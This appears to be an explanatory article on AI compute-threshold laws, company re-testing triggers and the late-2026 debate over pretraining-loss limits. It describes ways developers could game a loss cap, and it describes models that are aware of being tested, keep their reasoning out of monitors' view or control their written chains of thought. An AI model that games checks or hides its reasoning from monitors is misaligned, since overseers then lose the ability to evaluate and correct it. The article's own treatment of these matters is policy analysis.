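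Cursor's Composer 2.5 shows how the rule works. According to Cursor's chart, Moonshot's training of Kimi K2 and K2.5 supplied 15% of the total compute, or about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which puts the one-third threshold at 2 × 10²⁴. Cursor's own training took about 3.4 × 10²⁵, or 17 times the threshold, so Cursor would count as the provider of a new model if it offered Composer in the EU. This would be true even if Cursor had overstated its own compute tenfold. The combined total of 4 × 10²⁵ is also above the Act's threshold for systemic risk, though below the American one.

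Few modifications have used a third as much compute as the original model's training, the level at which legal responsibility would pass to the modifier. R1, the best-known post-training project of 2025, added about 5% to the GPU-hours DeepSeek had used to train V3. If an outside company had made R1 from V3, it would have needed about six times as many GPU-hours to reach a third, so legal responsibility for the model would have stayed with DeepSeek.

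The one-third rule applies to developers other than the model's original provider. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pretraining run and to include anything the same provider later does to the model. The provider must keep its documentation and risk assessment up to date, but a new version number doesn't by itself make it a new model.

| Law | Threshold | Does post-training count? | What happens with a new version |
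|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | New report if the model is new or substantially modified |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | New report if the model is new or substantially modified |
| AI Act (EU) | 10²⁵ FLOP for systemic risk | Yes | The provider's own update is the same model; an outsider becomes the provider above one third |

### Claude models below the threshold

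In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took much less. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points to Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes RL and other post-training, so later tuning can't have pushed these models over the American threshold.

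The word "most" in the statement allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He thinks the statement more likely describes Opus 4.5 to 4.8. If he is right, the laws still cover Anthropic and its strongest products, but not some models that were at or near the frontier when they were released.

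According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that algorithms have improved so quickly that training compute is now a much worse guide to capability than pretraining loss. He thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on one model. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP.

Cutting the threshold tenfold, to 10²⁵ FLOP, would help for a while. By the usual rule of thumb, that is roughly the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek V4-Pro, a leading open-weight model from early 2026. But in Patel and Han's small-scale experiments, better data and design made pretraining about 1.9 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need only 10²⁵ in about three and a half years, possibly sooner if AI is speeding up research as much as METR believes.

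Falling compute requirements also make runs harder to detect. An Nvidia H100 chip does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a well-run training job. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore need about 32,000 of these chips, and one of 10²⁵ FLOP about 3,200. backslashN worries about this because many proposals for international agreements depend on monitoring large clusters, and small, unmonitored ones may soon be enough to train a dangerous model.

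### When a company tests a new version in full

Under New York's law, developers define in their own frameworks when a model has changed enough to need a new report, so their policies matter even where a law applies.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy, since changed, required a comprehensive assessment if a model showed a fourfold increase in effective compute on automated tests in risky fields, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so a model trained with twice the compute and twice the efficiency would have four times the effective compute. Google DeepMind aimed, in its first framework, also from 2024, to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning.

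Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had fully assessed, rather than with the previous release. If four successive updates each raised effective compute by a factor of 1.5, none would reach the fourfold threshold alone, but the fourth would bring the total increase to a factor of about 5.1 and require a full assessment. Post-training could also trigger an assessment, because the threshold depended on what the model could do. Epoch AI's central estimate is that reasoning training yields a gain equivalent to about ten times as much pretraining compute, which would have exceeded the threshold in one step.

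The six-month condition suits the current pace of releases less well. By Segreto's count, Anthropic released a flagship model every 29 days on average in 2026, so six months would now cover about six releases. Effective compute is also hard to measure when a model improves a lot in mathematics and code but little elsewhere.

In 2026 Anthropic replaced the trigger with a more flexible system. It publishes a Risk Report on its models as a group every three to six months, and the system card for an important release explains whether the new model changes that assessment. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as an upgrade to Opus 5 but still reports tests for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and misalignment. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on biological and chemical risks, and it kept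 its August report's conclusion about the overall risk from misalignment.

This approach avoids repeating a whole assessment for every small update, and it allows a model whose capabilities jump to be assessed before it reaches a compute threshold. But it relies more on the company's judgement about which changes are important. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar rule, covering every new frontier model, as well as smaller updates and distilled models if they turn out to be unexpectedly capable. A company can discover unexpected capabilities only by running some tests on every update, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed that they have to be the right tests.

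### Pachocki's case for common limits

In late 2026 the two companies' chief scientists began to argue about a different kind of rule, one that would limit the models themselves. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Pachocki had written in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. On 22 November he proposed a way to decide when to slow down.

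Pachocki thinks surprising new capabilities mainly come from better compression. A measure of compression such as pretraining loss could therefore serve as a shared benchmark of general intelligence, regardless of how much of the research AI systems were doing. Pretraining loss covers a broad range of abilities in one number, doesn't max out as other benchmarks do, and can be measured before RL begins. It may also give warning of abilities that nobody has yet thought to test.

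Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage, in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, and says he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects today's methods of auditing models to work less well by then, and models to become more aware of being tested or trained. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models before anyone uses them, and to commit to not crossing a first limit until they can monitor AI behaviour better. His example of a suitable milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which one model checks another's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

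That window may be close. OpenAI's internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November. If the loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, the recent rate that Cotra and Denain measured, it will reach 0.70 about two and a half months after that and 0.68 after about four months. Reaching 0.70 would have taken a year and a half at the rate before 2026.

According to Zvi, Cotra welcomed the data and called perplexity a natural metric for limits. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus wasn't sure it was the right metric but thought it much better than compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from needing less compute. Zvi supports publishing the numbers, though he has doubts about comparing them between companies.

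Davidmanheim explains why a simple limit on loss per token could cause a dispute. Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic's models would look closer to the limit. OpenAI employees replied that the company hadn't proposed a specific rule and that adjusting for the difference was easy. Measuring loss per byte, as DeepSeek does, would solve this part of the problem.

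Agreeing on the text is harder. Both companies now use private data, and a shared test would need text that neither had trained on or could obtain in advance, so an outside body would probably have to hold it.

### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan replied on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be, but that it has three drawbacks as a limit.

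First, loss doesn't measure progress from RL. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Anthropic's three Sonnet models also improved at a constant loss. Ivanov's estimate that open-weight models improve about 52% as fast at fixed loss implies that a cap would at most halve the pace of progress. The slowdown would be smaller if developers responded by moving more resources into post-training.

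Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make the measured loss look worse with almost no downside. 机器之心 lists several of his examples. Developers usually make smaller weight adjustments near the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, so changing that schedule would leave it higher. They could also add other training objectives, use a design that isn't trained on ordinary next-token prediction, or let the format of the test data differ from that of the training data. These changes wouldn't necessarily weaken the model after RL.

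Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a company has little reason to avoid raising it to stay within a limit. A general capability index is harder to game this way, because to score lower a company would have to sell a worse product or hide what its model can do, and an auditor would be more likely to catch that.

Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, as long as nobody deliberately sabotages the score on a particular dataset. That is reasonable, but a binding limit on loss would give companies a motive for such sabotage, so loss is safer as a warning sign that they report voluntarily.

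Third, Kaplan argues that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards riskier training. They could train a smaller base model with much more RL, or move some next-token prediction into the RL stage, where the limit wouldn't count it. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, and a flawed reward in even one can teach a model bad behaviour. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

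His evidence includes the misalignment scores of the four Claude models that Anthropic post-trained together. The scores improved with the strength of the base model, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. One problem is that Fable 5.2 was the most aware of being tested. The scores also don't test the claim directly, because they compare different base models after similar post-training, while a cap would lead to weaker base models with much more RL. A better experiment would train two models to the same capability, one mainly through pretraining and the other mainly through RL, and compare how they behave.

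### Reasoning that monitors can't read

OpenAI's main worry about stronger base models is that they may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A model with a weak base has to work through a hard problem step by step in text that a monitor can read, but a stronger one may reach the answer within a few tokens, leaving little to inspect.

Kaplan accepts that this is happening. According to 机器之心, he cites OpenAI's finding that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was somewhat harder to read, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when told to. Kaplan replies that monitors can improve along with the models they watch, and that limiting pretraining but not RL would be more dangerous overall.

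A better monitor can help when a model's written reasoning is subtle or hard to follow, but if the model doesn't write its reasoning down, the monitor has to rely on the model's actions or on methods that examine its internal computation. Heavier RL doesn't guarantee readable reasoning, as DeepSeek found with R1-Zero. A cap on pretraining might preserve some visibility into a model's reasoning, but a company that made up for the cap with more RL could lose it again.

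### Other ways to slow development

Another weakness of a cap on finished models, or on any measure of capability, is that developers can keep improving their methods while they wait, as Lorica notes. When the limit rises, they can use all the improvements at once. OpenAI's rapid progress in 2026 may be an example, if gw is right that a backlog of research built up while its pretraining had stalled.

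In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman prefers limits on a company's compute, which would slow research as well as training. His second choice is a delay before a developer may deploy each new model.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also measure the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Both companies have agreed to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, so they could test models before release. Such access matters because in November Anthropic's strongest internal model was well ahead of anything it sold.

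Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. The three internal models Anthropic disclosed came roughly six weeks apart, so at that pace researchers would go without the newest model for about a third of each cycle. They would still have the previous model, which limits how much the wait slows them down.

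### Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run

On 30 November Amodei announced a much larger delay. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

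Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from RL, pretraining and inference to projects such as alignment. The reassignment could slow the company's progress more than the pretraining delay, since it affects post-training too.

Amodei considers stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he called for mandatory outside testing and for a law that could block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds if safety hadn't kept up. Such a law would apply whether the capability came from pretraining, RL or a better harness, but someone would have to test the model for that capability after every significant update.

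Customers may hardly notice the delay. At Anthropic's recent pace of about 2.4 AECI points a month, six weeks of lost progress would amount to about 3.3 points. The internal model Anthropic already had in November scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2, so the company could release a clearly better Claude before the postponed run produces anything.
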